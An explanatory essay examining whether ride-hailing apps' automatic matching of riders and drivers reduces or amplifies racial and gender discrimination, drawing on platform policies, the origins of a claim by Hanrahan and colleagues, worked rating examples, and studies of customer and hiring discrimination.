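# Ride-hailing matching without a choice of driver or rider, and discrimination by race and gender

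## How does a ride-hailing app pair people, and what choices are left?

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft let people order car rides through phone apps, mostly from drivers who use their own cars. Uber started in San Francisco in 2009 and had reached more than 400 cities by the time McGregor, Brown and colleagues wrote *On-Demand Taxi Driving* (2016), an interview study of drivers and passengers in San Francisco and London. In both apps, software called a matching algorithm assigns drivers to requests, in place of a dispatcher or a street hail, so riders and drivers do not choose each other.

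This arrangement interests people who study discrimination because taxi drivers have often passed Black passengers by, which a driver who cannot choose riders is unable to do. But drivers and riders can still cancel the ride or leave a low rating if they dislike the person they are assigned, and some researchers think this does more harm than letting people choose each other. Whether they are right depends first on what each person can see and do at each stage of a ride.

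### From the request to the offer

A rider who has registered a payment card sets a pickup point and a destination and requests a car. In Uber's early days, the software sent the request to the closest available driver. This suited whoever asked first but could leave the next rider waiting for a car from across town. Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* gives an example with two riders and two cars. If the first rider gets the closest car, one rider waits two minutes and the other nine, for a total of eleven. If the software holds the requests for a few seconds and matches them together, it can find each rider a car four minutes away, for a total of eight. Uber now matches riders and drivers in batches like this. Location matters most, but the type of car and local arrangements such as airport queues also matter. Uber does not list race or gender as factors, though newer features let some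 users ask for a driver or rider of a given gender.

Platforms try to keep waits short because riders cancel when they wait too long. A driver takes about ten seconds on average to decline a trip, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *A Matching Mechanism to Reduce Uber/Lyft Customer Wait, Improve Revenue*, so a rider turned down by twelve drivers in an airport queue has lost two minutes, and many riders cancel at that point. The closest car is therefore not always the best one to send. Erhun Özkan and Amy Ward, whose work features in Chicago Booth's *Hiring Is a Headache*, designed an algorithm that accepts slightly longer waits for some riders in order to spread drivers better across a service area. Software designed to avoid refusals could in principle also learn which drivers refuse which riders, and it would then reproduce the drivers' prejudices without being instructed to. Uber's description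 of its matching does not mention this kind of learning.

The driver's phone then shows the offer. In 2018, an Uber driver saw a map with the route to the rider, the type of trip, the rider's average rating, the time and distance to the pickup, and any surge multiplier (a price increase at busy times). The rider's name appeared only after the driver had accepted, so a driver who wanted to act on the name had to cancel, according to *Using information to curb racial discrimination* (Knittel, 2024), the registration of an experiment on that screen. McGregor and colleagues describe an earlier Uber screen that already showed the name, but this conflicts with other accounts from 2016. According to the Cato Institute's summary of experiments by Ge and colleagues, Lyft at that time showed the rider's name, and a photo if the rider had uploaded one, before the driver responded to the offer.

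Destinations, by contrast, have become more visible to drivers. Most Uber drivers used to learn the fare and the drop-off point only after accepting a ride, according to The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022). Uber began showing both in advance in some American cities in 2021, and its *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025) announced an expansion to more of the country. Lyft drivers in most regions now see the pay, both addresses, the estimated time and distance, and a map of the whole ride before they answer, according to Lyft's *Upfront pay is here* (2024). Neither company's list of these details includes the rider's name or photo, but in a segregated city an address also gives some indication of the rider's race.

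### Declining, and avoiding an area

In 2016, McGregor and colleagues reported that Uber required drivers to accept 80 per cent of requests, a rule they thought took away much of the driver's control over whom to carry. Uber has since dropped the rule. Its *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a set of slides that Minnesota's labour department published, lists acceptance and cancellation rates among the things that do not lead to deactivation, meaning the loss of access to the app.

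Drivers who decline many requests still face smaller penalties. In Mexico, Uber calculates a driver's acceptance rate as the share accepted of the last 100 requests it sent to that driver alone, according to its page *Understanding acceptance and cancellation rates*. Letting an offer expire counts as a refusal. The rate affects the driver's status in Uber's loyalty scheme, Uber Pro, and therefore the rewards available. Uber may also switch a driver offline for a while after several refusals in a row. Lyft's *Introducing Bigger, Better Rewards* (2025) lists acceptance as one of four goals that a driver must meet to collect rewards, and a high rate earns up to three points per dollar instead of one.

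Drivers do have some choice of trips. Uber's Trip Radar lets a driver look through requests in the area and pick among them, as The Express Tribune described the plan for it, and ignoring those requests does not lower the driver's acceptance rate. Drivers can also limit rides by area. Lyft's rewards include six location filters a day, according to Lyft's *Fuel your drive and your wallet*, and Uber once let its top-ranked drivers receive only rides that started and ended in areas they had selected.

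Uber's Community Guidelines for the United States and Canada allow drivers to decline trips that do not suit them. But drivers may not refuse requests, or use the app's features to avoid them, solely to stay away from a neighbourhood because of the people who live there. Filtering out a district takes the same action in the app whether the driver wants to avoid its traffic or its residents, and only the driver knows the reason.

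### After the driver accepts

The rider and driver learn who the other is when the driver accepts the trip. The rider can now see the driver's first name, photo, car and number plate, and can open a profile with the driver's languages, hobbies and compliments from earlier riders, according to Uber's *Driver profiles*. The driver can see the rider's name. Either can still cancel.

For drivers, Uber calculates a cancellation rate over the last 100 accepted trips, leaving out no-shows where it can, and again ties the result to status and rewards. Uber does not close an account because of the rate alone. But under its *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026), a driver who accepts trips without meaning to complete them, or who gets riders to cancel, commits fraud and may lose access. Lyft's rewards programme also sets a maximum cancellation rate. Under Lyft's older rule, in *Ratings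 and cancellations* (2019), 15 cancellations in 100 accepted rides put a driver's account at risk.

Lyft's 2019 list of acceptable reasons to cancel included a passenger who makes the driver uncomfortable, and the company still tells drivers, in *Safety for all means looking out for our drivers*, that they can cancel any ride that makes them feel unsafe. Driving strangers can be dangerous, so it is hard to see how a company could do otherwise. But prejudice can easily pass for fear, and the same page's ban on discrimination relies on someone telling the two apart.

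### Ratings, tips and meeting again

At the end of the ride, the driver and rider rate each other from one to five stars. Since 2018, Uber riders have also been able to rate and tip while still in the car (Reisinger, 2018). Uber averages a driver's last 500 ratings and does not show the driver who gave each one. Drivers and riders whose average falls below the city's minimum may lose access to the app. Lyft publishes no minimum score, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Lyft Deactivation*, though low ratings can still get a driver removed.

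One malicious one-star rating instead of five stars lowers an Uber driver's average by only 0.008 of a point. But if a tenth of riders take off one star because of who the driver is, the average drops by 0.1 and stays there for as long as those riders keep doing it.

Uber bans ratings based on race, sex and similar traits, and its Colorado policy says it excludes ratings from "overly negative or biased riders". Elsewhere Uber describes these riders as people who frequently give low ratings. That description would cover a rider who is harsh to every driver, but it could miss one who is harsh only to drivers of one group and meets them on, say, one trip in five. Uber's examples of discriminatory behaviour do not include tipping.

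Ratings also affect how later rides are matched. Drivers see a rider's average rating when deciding whether to accept a request, though many passengers McGregor and colleagues interviewed did not know that drivers rated them. In Costa Rica, Uber advertises higher matching priority to drivers as a reward for good ratings, few cancellations and high acceptance rates. A driver there who gets unfairly low ratings may therefore also wait longer for work.

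Riders and drivers have some control over whether they meet again. An Uber driver who gives a rider one star never gets that rider's requests again, and a driver who gives two or three stars can choose the same outcome, according to Uber's *Introducing big updates, informed by your experiences*. When a rider gives a driver one star, Uber promises only to "try not to match" the two again, according to its *Receipts and Driver Ratings*. Lyft drivers can block any passenger after a ride, and Lyft's *Tools to take your drive further* says the company automatically blocks a passenger if the driver gives three stars or fewer for safety reasons. Lyft riders can also mark a driver as a favourite, which gives that driver first pick of their scheduled rides. More than 1.5 million riders did so in the first three months, Bird (2025) reported in *New driver improvements to take your drive further*. These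 tools work only after a first meeting that neither person chose, but over many rides they let people narrow down whom they might meet.

### Street, profile and automatic assignment

Taxi drivers on the street choose passengers by sight. A London black-cab driver told McGregor and colleagues that "you have an interview at the door" before the passenger gets in. In an experiment by Ge and colleagues, summarised by the Cato Institute, the first taxi stopped for white testers about 60 per cent of the time and for Black testers less than 20 per cent. No white tester saw more than four taxis go past before one stopped, while Black testers saw six or seven go past in a fifth of the trials. McGregor and colleagues cite older estimates of a much smaller gap, with taxis 11 or 25 per cent less likely to stop for a Black passenger. Drivers could also discriminate without seeing the passenger, by refusing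 telephone bookings from certain districts.

On platforms with profiles, such as the lodging site Airbnb, both sides look at names, photos and descriptions before deciding. People who resemble each other in class, age, ethnicity or lifestyle often end up together, according to research on Airbnb and the hospitality site Couchsurfing that McGregor and colleagues discuss.

With automatic assignment, the app makes a single offer instead of showing a list of options. Apart from Trip Radar and the filters, the driver can only accept the rider offered or refuse and wait for the software to pick another. The rider has much the same choice once the driver's photo appears.

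### Likeness by choice, likeness by place

Homophily is sociologists' term for the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. It can show up in a set of rides for two reasons. Choice homophily occurs when a rider looks through drivers' photos and picks one of her own ethnicity. Induced homophily occurs when she gets a driver of her own ethnicity because most people who drive near her home share it, which can happen without anyone having a preference.

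Discrimination also comes in two kinds. A driver who cancels on a rider with a Black-sounding name because he dislikes having Black people in his car practises taste-based discrimination. He would cancel even if he knew that the ride was safe and the tip generous. A driver who cancels because he takes the name as a sign of a poor tip or a risk of robbery practises statistical discrimination, which means he uses the rider's group to guess at something he cannot see. The guess may have some basis. In Northern Ireland, where sectarian killers murdered many taxi drivers, drivers assessed passengers before letting them in, and distaste alone is unlikely to explain that. Both kinds feel the same to a harmless rider who is refused, but better information about the rider should reduce only statistical discrimination. This is one reason experimenters have varied what drivers see and when.

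Automatic assignment removes most choice homophily as long as vetoes stay fairly rare. If half the riders and half the drivers in a city belong to group A and half to group B, and the software pairs them at random, half of all offers join people of the same group. If every driver then refuses one in ten riders from the other group and none from their own, 50 same-group rides and 45 mixed rides go ahead out of every 100 offers, so the same-group share rises from 50 to about 53 per cent. If drivers could instead choose from a menu of profiles, and always took their own group when possible, the share might come close to 100 per cent. The small rise under random pairing is a poor measure of harm, because the five refused riders still had to wait for another car.

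Removing choice leaves induced homophily unchanged. Suppose no one in the same city has any preference, but the north is 80 per cent A and the south is 80 per cent B. Drivers wait near home, and each request goes to the nearest car. In the north, the probability that driver and rider both belong to A is 0.8 × 0.8, and the probability that both belong to B is 0.2 × 0.2, which makes 0.68 altogether. The south gives the same total, so 68 per cent of rides pair people of the same group, a far bigger shift than the vetoes produced.

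Real drivers do not stay near home. One London driver told McGregor and colleagues about taking a passenger to Wimbledon, expecting to drive back empty, and getting a new job there at once. If half the drivers waiting in each district had come from anywhere in the city, the figure in the example would fall to 59 per cent. Location filters would raise it again. The number for any city depends on where its drivers are when requests come in, and a company that matches by location has little reason to change that number.

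A driver's location affects their pay as well as which riders they are paired with. Bokányi and Hannák (2019), in *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality*, simulated a city in which identical drivers work a 40-hour week and each request goes to the closest car. With many taxis and few requests, the Gini coefficient of their incomes (0 if all earn the same, close to 1 if one driver earns everything) reached 0.45. When demand was high, it fell almost to zero, at least in a city where pickups and drop-offs happen in the same places. The model is much simpler than Uber's systems and doesn't divide drivers into groups. But if drivers of one group tend to wait in districts with few requests, they would earn less under closest-car assignment, even if no driver or rider ever refused anyone.

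## Where does the claim come from, and what exactly does it say?

The claim that removing choice makes bias worse comes from two sentences in the literature review of *The Roots of Bias on Uber* (2017), Hanrahan, Ma and Yuan's study of what drivers wrote about prejudice on an online forum. They note that some people expect Uber's matching algorithm to reduce racial and gender bias, but they argue the opposite. They say that because users can't choose their driver or passenger, the algorithm "deepens the negative effect of expected homophily" for both, and a user who would have avoided someone may give them a low rating instead.

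Hanrahan and colleagues credit this point to the interview study by McGregor and colleagues and do not test it. The forum posts they study come from drivers who suspected that prejudice had lowered their ratings, so the posts cannot show how those drivers would have fared if riders could have chosen their drivers.

### What the cited paper argues

McGregor and colleagues come close to saying the reverse, writing that Uber's central control of matching "alleviates some of the potential for discrimination" because its users, unlike Airbnb's, do not choose their matches. Their support for this is modest, since they cite Uber's own newsroom as evidence that Uber reduces discrimination by drivers.

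McGregor and colleagues then add that passengers' expectations of similarity may still affect who can succeed as an Uber driver, and how easily. They worry that this could push out people who used to find work in low-paid jobs such as taxi driving. They also suggest, both here and when discussing ratings, that minority drivers may have to work harder to overcome passengers' preconceptions. But they never argue that the lack of choice causes these problems or makes them worse. Their paper contains neither the phrase "expected homophily" nor the idea that low ratings replace avoidance.

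Hanrahan and colleagues were probably citing *On-Demand Taxi Driving*. They date their source to 2017, but that paper is the only work in their reference list with McGregor as first author. Its conference abstract, by Brown, McGregor and colleagues, covers skills, pay and working conditions and mentions neither homophily nor discrimination, so the remark about similarity was a side point in the paper.

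The part about ratings more likely comes from *Discriminating Tastes* (Rosenblat, Barocas and colleagues, 2016), which Hanrahan and colleagues also cite. The paper argues that Uber lets passengers do much of a manager's job. American law forbids a company to fire workers because of their race, but Uber can remove a driver for low ratings without knowing whether prejudice lowered them. The paper cites research on ordinary workplaces, where managers may give higher ratings to workers who resemble them. Whether Uber's passengers do the same is, in the paper's words, "an open empirical question", because outsiders lack the data. The paper does not compare Uber with a platform that lets passengers choose their driver.

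A post on the labour-law blog OnLabor links choice and ratings more clearly. According to the post, hiding names and photos can reduce bias when a driver and rider are first matched, but they still rate each other after the trip, and prejudice can affect those ratings. The post does not argue that the total harm grows, and it credits Uber and Lyft with easing "hailing while black".

### What the interviews can support

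McGregor and colleagues interviewed 32 people in London and San Francisco: 17 Uber drivers, eight taxi and minicab drivers, and seven Uber passengers. They also spoke to a union official and the general manager of Uber London, and observed more than fifty rides. They met most of the drivers by taking a ride with them, so many of the Uber drivers were talking to a customer who could rate them afterwards. They found the passengers through social media and a mailing list at a US company, and only one of the seven was in London.

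The interviews covered learning the job, navigation, the driver's last fare and dealings with customers. Discrimination was not a listed topic, and the paper does not give any interviewee's race.

The evidence about similarity is the remark "Uber drivers are like me", which McGregor and colleagues attribute to their passengers. These passengers assumed taxi drivers would be unsociable and expected better conversation from Uber drivers. Some San Francisco drivers also did not want to be associated with taxi drivers, and many of the Uber drivers were students or had other jobs, including a paramedic and a video editor. The remark may therefore be about class or manners as much as race. It also comes from satisfied customers, and none of the passengers quoted in the paper describes giving a driver a lower rating for being different.

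### Two meanings of expected homophily

Hanrahan and colleagues do not define expected homophily, and it could mean either of two things.

A rider may expect the driver to be someone like her, as the passengers in San Francisco apparently did. If the app sends someone different, she may feel let down and take off a star, even if she has nothing against the driver's group. This effect should fade as she meets a wider range of drivers and stops expecting a particular kind.

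Alternatively, a driver may expect riders to prefer someone like themselves, and change his behaviour accordingly. OnLabor quotes a driver called Hass, who had low ratings when he started with Uber. He put out sweets and water, but that did not help. Then he cut his name in half to make it sound more American, and two months later his rating had jumped. New drivers may also get better with practice, so we can't tell from one story whether the name was the reason. But if a driver hides who he is because he expects prejudice, that is a burden on him whether or not his riders are prejudiced.

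Both expectations differ from homophily, and the argument about ratings holds with ordinary homophily. A rider who dislikes having a driver from another group can give that driver a low rating without having expected anything beforehand.

### The argument in steps

Neither paper sets out the full argument. In its strongest form, it goes like this:

1. Some riders prefer drivers from their own group, or expect one and feel let down.
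2. On a platform with profiles, these riders book someone else. The driver loses their fares but never gets a rating from them.
3. With automatic assignment, most of these riders end up in the driver's car, because cancelling means waiting for another one.
4. Some of them give the driver fewer stars than they would give a driver from their own group for the same ride.
5. The company averages these ratings with everyone else's and uses the average to decide who can keep driving.
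6. A minority of riders can therefore cost the driver the fares of all riders, including those who have no prejudice.

The last step could make automatic assignment worse than choice, because a low rating can contribute to a driver losing every rider's business, while a rider who avoids a driver withholds only her own.

The company's use of ratings affects even drivers who stay above the cut-off. Rosenblat and colleagues describe offers of guaranteed hourly pay, such as $22, which drivers lost if their ratings during those hours were too low. Hanrahan and colleagues add that a star rating comes with no explanation. They imagine a prejudiced passenger phoning a taxi firm to complain, where a supervisor who knows the driver might notice the prejudice, whereas an app records only a number.

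The third and fourth steps are the weakest because they depend on how many biased riders go through with the ride and then act on their bias. A low rating can also prevent two people from being matched again, so a biased rider can use one to both lower a driver's average and avoid that driver. Under Lyft's 2019 rules, a rating of three stars or fewer from either person prevented another match.

Hanrahan and colleagues apply their claim to passengers as well. A driver who is prejudiced against a passenger's group can lower the passenger's average rating. Other drivers, who may not share the prejudice, may then decline that passenger's requests because of the rating.

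### Worse than what?

The two sentences in *The Roots of Bias on Uber* make two claims. The first is that bias riders can no longer express by avoiding a driver shows up in ratings instead (displacement). The second is that the total harm is greater than it would be under some alternative (amplification). Displacement can happen even when the total harm falls. Suppose ten riders who would have avoided a driver now ride with him, and two of them each give him one star less. He gains ten fares, and his average over 500 ratings drops by 0.004 of a point.

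Whether ride-hailing amplifies discrimination depends on what it is compared with. If the comparison is with taxis, the answer may differ for passengers and drivers. Taxi drivers could refuse passengers on sight, so automatic assignment may help Black passengers a good deal. But taxi drivers had little to fear from ratings. In a 1959 study that McGregor and colleagues cite, the sociologist Fred Davis called the cab driver a "practitioner without reputation", because a driver in a large city would probably never meet the same passenger twice. An app could therefore reduce discrimination against passengers and increase it against drivers. The increase would come more from ratings than from the loss of choice, since people who hail taxis don't have much choice of driver either.

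Hanrahan and colleagues' wording implies a comparison with a platform where people can choose their driver or rider. Drivers lose work to prejudice on such platforms too. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) models a large ridesharing platform where passengers choose their drivers and drivers set their own prices. Passengers began with too low an opinion of minority drivers, and reviews gradually corrected it. If passengers' beliefs were correct from the start, a new minority driver could expect to get 5.8 per cent more value from the platform. The gap in expected value due to discrimination was €16.9 with correct beliefs and €49.1 if the biased beliefs persisted.

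When riders choose their driver, a new driver needs passengers before reviews can help, whereas automatic assignment provides passengers straight away. Removing choice might therefore reduce the harm faster if most prejudice consists of mistaken beliefs that a good ride can correct. But if prejudice is mostly dislike, good rides may change nothing and the low ratings will continue.

A third possible comparison is with a market without bias. Any fare lost or lower rating received because of prejudice then counts as harm, whether or not riders can choose their driver. This comparison can show how much drivers lose to prejudice, but not that automatic assignment increased those losses.

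A company could also keep automatic assignment and change how it uses ratings. Hanrahan and colleagues recommend something close to this. They want low ratings and refusals to be more visible, and they suggest that Uber track how each passenger rates different groups and give less weight to ratings from passengers who show a systematic bias. They do not suggest letting passengers choose their driver.

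### A hypothetical driver

Suppose a driver gets an average of 4.9 stars from unbiased riders, 20 per cent of riders are biased against him, and the company removes drivers who fall below 4.6. That cut-off is realistic. Rosenblat and colleagues put Uber's at around 4.6 in 2016, and Willamette University (2022) gave the same figure in its summary of a law review article by Keith Cunningham-Parmeter.

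If riders can choose, the driver loses up to 20 per cent of his requests. He loses fewer if cars are scarce and biased riders accept any driver they can get. His income may also fall by less than his requests do, because he can fill some of the gaps with other riders.

Without choice, the biased riders get into his car and rate him. If they give him four stars, his average is 0.8 × 4.9 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.72. He keeps his job and all his fares, so he earns at least as much as he would with choice, although he has to drive people who dislike him. If they give him three stars, his average is 4.52 and he loses all his work.

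The driver falls below the cut-off if the biased share of his ratings multiplied by the rating penalty is greater than his margin. The penalty is the difference between the ratings he gets from unbiased and biased riders. The margin is his 4.9 average from unbiased riders minus the 4.6 cut-off, which is 0.3. If biased riders give him four stars, the product is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and he stays above the cut-off. If they give him three stars, it is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, and he falls below it. Riders who cancel or never rate him do not count towards the biased share, because it is a share of ratings.

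The outcome depends heavily on the driver's other ratings and on the local cut-off. In each of the following hypothetical cases, 20 per cent of ratings come from biased riders.

| Average from unbiased riders | Rating from biased riders | Overall average | Cut-off of 4.6 | Cut-off of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 4 | 4.72 | Stays | Stays |
| 4.9 | 3 | 4.52 | Removed | Stays |
| 4.7 | 4 | 4.56 | Removed | Stays |
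| 4.7 | 3 | 4.36 | Removed | Removed |

Uber has also used the lower cut-off. Its 2023 slides for Minnesota gave 4.5 as the minimum rating in Minneapolis–St Paul and called it "the lowest threshold in the country". Uber suspends drivers there who fall below it until they complete a course, then gives them several trips to improve their rating before any permanent removal. This helps drivers whose service was poor, but the course does nothing about prejudiced riders.

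Short runs of bad luck could also matter, because Rosenblat and colleagues found that some drivers received warnings based only on their last 25 or 50 trips. If unbiased riders always give the driver with the 4.72 long-run average exactly 4.9 on average, he falls below 4.6 over 25 ratings when at least nine come from biased riders. If 20 per cent of riders are biased, this happens about one time in twenty.

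Uber's filter for biased ratings might not help the driver in the example. The Minnesota slides describe it as covering one- and two-star ratings from "abusive riders", so three-star ratings would probably still count.

A group of drivers can get more work overall under automatic assignment even if some of them lose all of theirs. If 100 drivers each lose 20 per cent of their work when riders can choose, the total loss equals the full work of 20 drivers. The group loses more work under automatic assignment only if biased ratings remove more than 20 of them. In 2014, only 2 to 3 per cent of Uber drivers had ratings below 4.6, and riders gave three stars or fewer on 5 per cent of trips, according to an Uber guide described in Business Insider's *Uber's internal charts show how its driver-rating system actually works*. Losses on this scale therefore look unlikely for drivers in general. But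 the problem could be much larger in a small group without showing up in these figures, which may also leave out drivers whom Uber had already removed.

### What evidence would support or refute it?

The best test of displacement would follow the same riders before and after a platform removed choice. If riders who used to avoid a group of drivers started rating those drivers lower than others for similar rides, that would support displacement. If those riders rated all drivers alike, and did not cancel more or tip less, that would be evidence against it. A rating gap on Uber alone would be weaker evidence, because the same gap might exist on a platform with choice.

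Removing choice amplified the harm to minority drivers if they lost more income through low ratings and deactivation than they used to lose when riders could avoid them. Lower ratings alone don't show this, because the drivers could still have earned more after the change. The comparison has to include drivers who lost their accounts, since the average rating can rise when the worst-affected drivers leave. For passengers, the equivalent test compares refusals, waiting times and completed rides with those for taxis or a platform that allows choice.

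Researchers could test whether riders' expectations matter by asking riders before each ride what kind of driver they expect. If the lower ratings came mainly from riders who expected someone like themselves, that would suggest disappointment. If riders with no such expectation gave equally low ratings, simple preference would explain the ratings better. If drivers changed their names or avoided certain riders where no rating gap existed, the cause would be the prejudice they expected from riders.

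## What do hiring and service markets show about preference for one's own group?

People can discriminate without any preference of their own because they expect others to have one. A manager who has nothing against Black staff may still keep them away from customers if she thinks customers will object. *Diversity, Discrimination, and Performance* (Leonard and Levine, 2006) describes an American example in which the head of the restaurant chain Shoney's looked into weak sales at a branch. He noticed many Black employees in visible positions and many white customers, and told the branch manager to put more white staff up front. This had the same effect on Black staff whether or not he shared the prejudice he saw in his customers. His memo became part of a discrimination case that ended in a $132 million settlement.

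About 20 per cent of low-wage urban employers thought their customers disliked being served by Black staff, according to research that Leonard and Levine cite, and these employers were much less likely to hire Black men. Such beliefs are hard to correct. A manager who expects to lose customers if she hires a Black waiter hires someone else, and never learns whether anyone would have left.

### What recruiters expect

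Recruiters who screen applicants for other companies often earn bonuses for successful hires, so they care whether the employer will like a candidate and whether the candidate will take the job. In *Delegation in Hiring*, Cowgill and Perkowski (2024) hired 54 professional recruiters in the United States and gave each 16 invented applications for a junior software job, 864 in all. The applicants' names suggested their race and gender. Cowgill and Perkowski also varied the race, gender and education of the manager who would supposedly interview the applicants, and told some recruiters nothing about the manager. The recruiters decided whom to call back and estimated each candidate's chances of accepting an interview, passing it and accepting an offer.

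The recruiters expected candidates to care more about a manager's race and gender than managers would care about a candidate's. They estimated that a candidate was 5 percentage points less likely to accept an offer if the manager was a woman and 9 points less likely if the manager was Black. They expected managers to pass women about as often as men, and Black candidates 3 points more often than white ones.

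The estimates for managers are uncertain because each recruiter dealt with only one manager, which leaves few comparisons. The effects also stop being statistically significant once Cowgill and Perkowski adjust for the number of tests they ran. The recruiters' expectations had little visible effect on their decisions. They gave about one-third of the weight to how candidates would behave and two-thirds to how the employer would behave, but they called back about as many candidates for Black managers as for white ones. Their callback rate was 4 percentage points lower for female managers than for male ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

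The recruiters probably misjudged how candidates respond to a manager's gender. Cowgill and Perkowski asked about 250 software engineers how they would respond to similar managers. The recruiters thought candidates would be 12 points less likely to accept a job under a woman, but the engineers said they would be about 1 point more likely. The recruiters' guesses about race were closer to the engineers' answers, although the survey included no Black engineers. People may also hide their prejudices when answering hypothetical questions.

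Cowgill and Perkowski predicted that recruiters would pair candidates with managers who resembled them. They tested this in three ways and found little sign of it. Callbacks were 3 percentage points more likely when the candidate and manager were of the same race and 1 point more likely when they were of the same gender, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Recruiters mostly expected candidates to agree about which managers they would work for. The correlation between two candidates' expected choices averaged 0.48, compared with 0.14 between two managers' expected choices.

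The recruiters' answers fit a shared prejudice better than a preference for one's own group, which matters for the idea of expected homophily. If every group prefers its own, a minority driver should do well with minority riders, and letting people choose could bring them together. If most riders look down on the same group, including some riders who belong to it, choice protects that group's drivers far less.

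### Becker on prejudiced customers

The standard economic account of prejudiced customers comes from Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). Becker explained in his *Nobel Lecture* that he used "discrimination coefficients" to replace the usual assumptions that employers cared only about productivity, workers ignored who their colleagues were, and customers cared only about the goods. A coefficient measures how much someone's dislike of a group adds to the price they feel they are paying. A customer with a coefficient of 0.25 treats a $20 service from a member of that group as if it cost $25. If other workers charge $20, the customer will choose that worker only at a price of $16 or less.

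In this account, workers can protect themselves by avoiding people who are prejudiced against them. Becker argued that Black workers who could avoid prejudiced employers would suffer less than if they were spread across employers at random, according to Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination*. How well this works depends on how many employers are prejudiced and how many Black workers need jobs.

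The same reasoning applies to customers. Suppose 100 customers each need one worker, and 100 workers are available. Twenty of the customers are prejudiced against a group that includes 30 of the workers. If customers and workers can choose each other, all 30 can serve unprejudiced customers at the full price. If software pairs everyone at random, about six of the 30 will get a prejudiced customer. This is probably the best theoretical reason to think that removing choice could make things worse for minority drivers.

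But the protection fails when prejudice is widespread. If 80 of the 100 customers are prejudiced, only 20 of the 30 workers can find an unprejudiced one. The other ten must cut their prices or go without work, and competition from them lowers what all 30 can charge. Sorting also works only if workers know whom to avoid or prices can adjust until minority workers are paired with unprejudiced customers. Choice therefore helps minority workers most when prejudice is rare, which is also when random assignment harms them least.

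### How customers treat the people who serve them

Leonard and Levine tested whether reasoning like that used at Shoney's made business sense. They studied more than 800 stores of one large American company, with over 70,000 employees. Each store hired the equivalent of about three full workforces a year, so the racial mix of its staff changed much faster than its neighbourhood did. They could therefore see how a store's sales changed with its staff, and compare it with other stores in the same postcode. If customers prefer their own group, hiring more Hispanic staff should raise sales more in a heavily Hispanic area than elsewhere.

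Matching a store's staff to its neighbourhood by race or gender made almost no difference to sales. The exception was language. In an area where the share of Asian residents who spoke no English was 10 percentage points higher, a store whose share of Asian staff was 10 points higher gained about 7 per cent in sales. *Customer Discrimination* (Leonard, Levine and Giuliano, 2010), the published version of the research, found a modest rise in sales when staff resembled local people and concluded that customer discrimination was "neither strong nor pervasive".

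In the 2006 version, however, sales fell as the share of Black staff rose, and fell faster at higher shares. Leonard and Levine took this as a sign that many customers avoid stores with many Black employees. The result partly reflects differences between stores, so something else about those stores could explain it. Sales figures may also miss some prejudice, because a customer who dislikes one shop assistant can buy the same shirt from another.

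Bar and Zussman (2017), in *Customer Discrimination*, used surveys, field data and a natural experiment to study labour-intensive services in Israel. A significant share of Jewish customers preferred firms with Jewish workers to firms with Arab workers, mostly because they worried about their personal safety. These preferences affected whom firms hired, and firms with Arab workers charged significantly less, as Becker's theory predicts. Workers may therefore earn less because of customers' fears, even when those customers do not think they dislike anyone.

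The study with the setting most like ride-hailing took place at an online travel agency with offices across sub-Saharan Africa. Software assigned customers to sales agents for a text chat, so neither side chose the other. For *Customer Discrimination in the Workplace*, Kelley, Lane and colleagues (2023) had the company give each agent a new first name every day, chosen at random from lists of male and female names. A browser plug-in hid the names from the agents, so they could not behave differently because of them. The experiment covered six agents, all women, and more than 2,000 customer chats in 2019.

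The same agents used male names on some days and female names on others. Under a male name, 7.6 per cent of chats led to a purchase within 48 hours. A female name lowered that by 3.8 points, or half. Customers also replied more slowly to female names and were less likely to discuss a purchase, but they did not haggle more, and they rarely harassed agents under either kind of name. The company would have recorded the lost sales as poor selling by the agents.

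Kelley and colleagues then compared the company's male and female agents under normal conditions and found that they sold about equally well. If customers' prejudice reduced the women's sales, the women must have been better at the job. Women made up about two-thirds of the agents, so they had not left the job to avoid prejudiced customers, perhaps because other jobs were no better.

Six agents at one company are a small sample for a general estimate. Kelley and colleagues also did not know the customers' gender, so they could not tell whether men were favouring men or whether women bought less from women too. Their result is strong evidence that customers can treat assigned workers unequally, but it provides little evidence about whether customers prefer their own group.

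### Taste or missing information

In Becker's theory, people with a taste for their own group will give something up to deal with its members. They should still do so when they know a lot about the individuals they are choosing between, whereas better information should weaken statistical discrimination.

Gallen and Wasserman (2022), in *Does Information Affect Homophily?*, tested whether students prefer mentors of their own gender. They first looked at a website where students at eight American colleges could write to former students for career advice. Women were 36 per cent more likely than men to contact a female mentor, after accounting for things like the student's subject and the mentor's occupation. This put women at a disadvantage, because female mentors were 12 per cent less likely than male mentors to answer their messages. But the students might have known things about the mentors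 that the researchers did not.

Gallen and Wasserman showed each of 834 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, 30 pairs of invented mentors. To encourage honest answers, they promised to use the students' choices to give them advice on finding mentors. The mentors differed at random in gender, occupation, availability and a few other traits. Students were 32 to 34 percentage points more likely to pick a mentor who had their preferred occupation. Women were also 9.3 points more likely to pick a woman. Dividing the second effect by the first implies that women would give up their preferred occupation 28 per cent of the time to get a female mentor. For men who wanted a male mentor, the figure was 5 per cent.

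Other students saw the same kinds of profiles with star ratings from an earlier student. These rated the mentor's knowledge of jobs, how friendly the mentor was, and how personal the advice was. With this information, the amount women would give up to get a female mentor fell to about zero. The earlier student's gender made no difference, which counts against the idea that women had mainly been worried about harassment by male mentors. When asked after making their choices, most women who cared about a mentor's gender said that female mentors were friendlier or easier to talk to, so they seem to have used gender to guess at something the ratings measured directly.

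Star ratings did not weaken every preference for similar people. Students who were the first in their family to attend college still preferred mentors with the same background, perhaps because they wanted a kind of experience that ratings could not describe.

The ratings in the survey were also random, so they didn't reflect anyone's prejudice. On a ride-hailing app, a rating can help riders guess less from a driver's name or photo, but it can also pass on the prejudices of earlier riders. Gallen and Wasserman's finding supports giving riders better information about drivers only if that information is fair.

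Managers may also favour their own group because they can judge its members better. In *Discrimination in Hiring*, Benson, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn used data on 48,755 new salespeople at a large American retailer, where managers in the same store were 2 to 3 per cent more likely to hire people of their own race. Workers hired by a manager of their own race were generally more productive, whereas managers who simply liked their own group should have accepted weaker applicants from it. Benson and colleagues also considered another explanation, that people work better under a manager of their own race. Either effect can produce segregated hiring even if managers don't dislike other groups.

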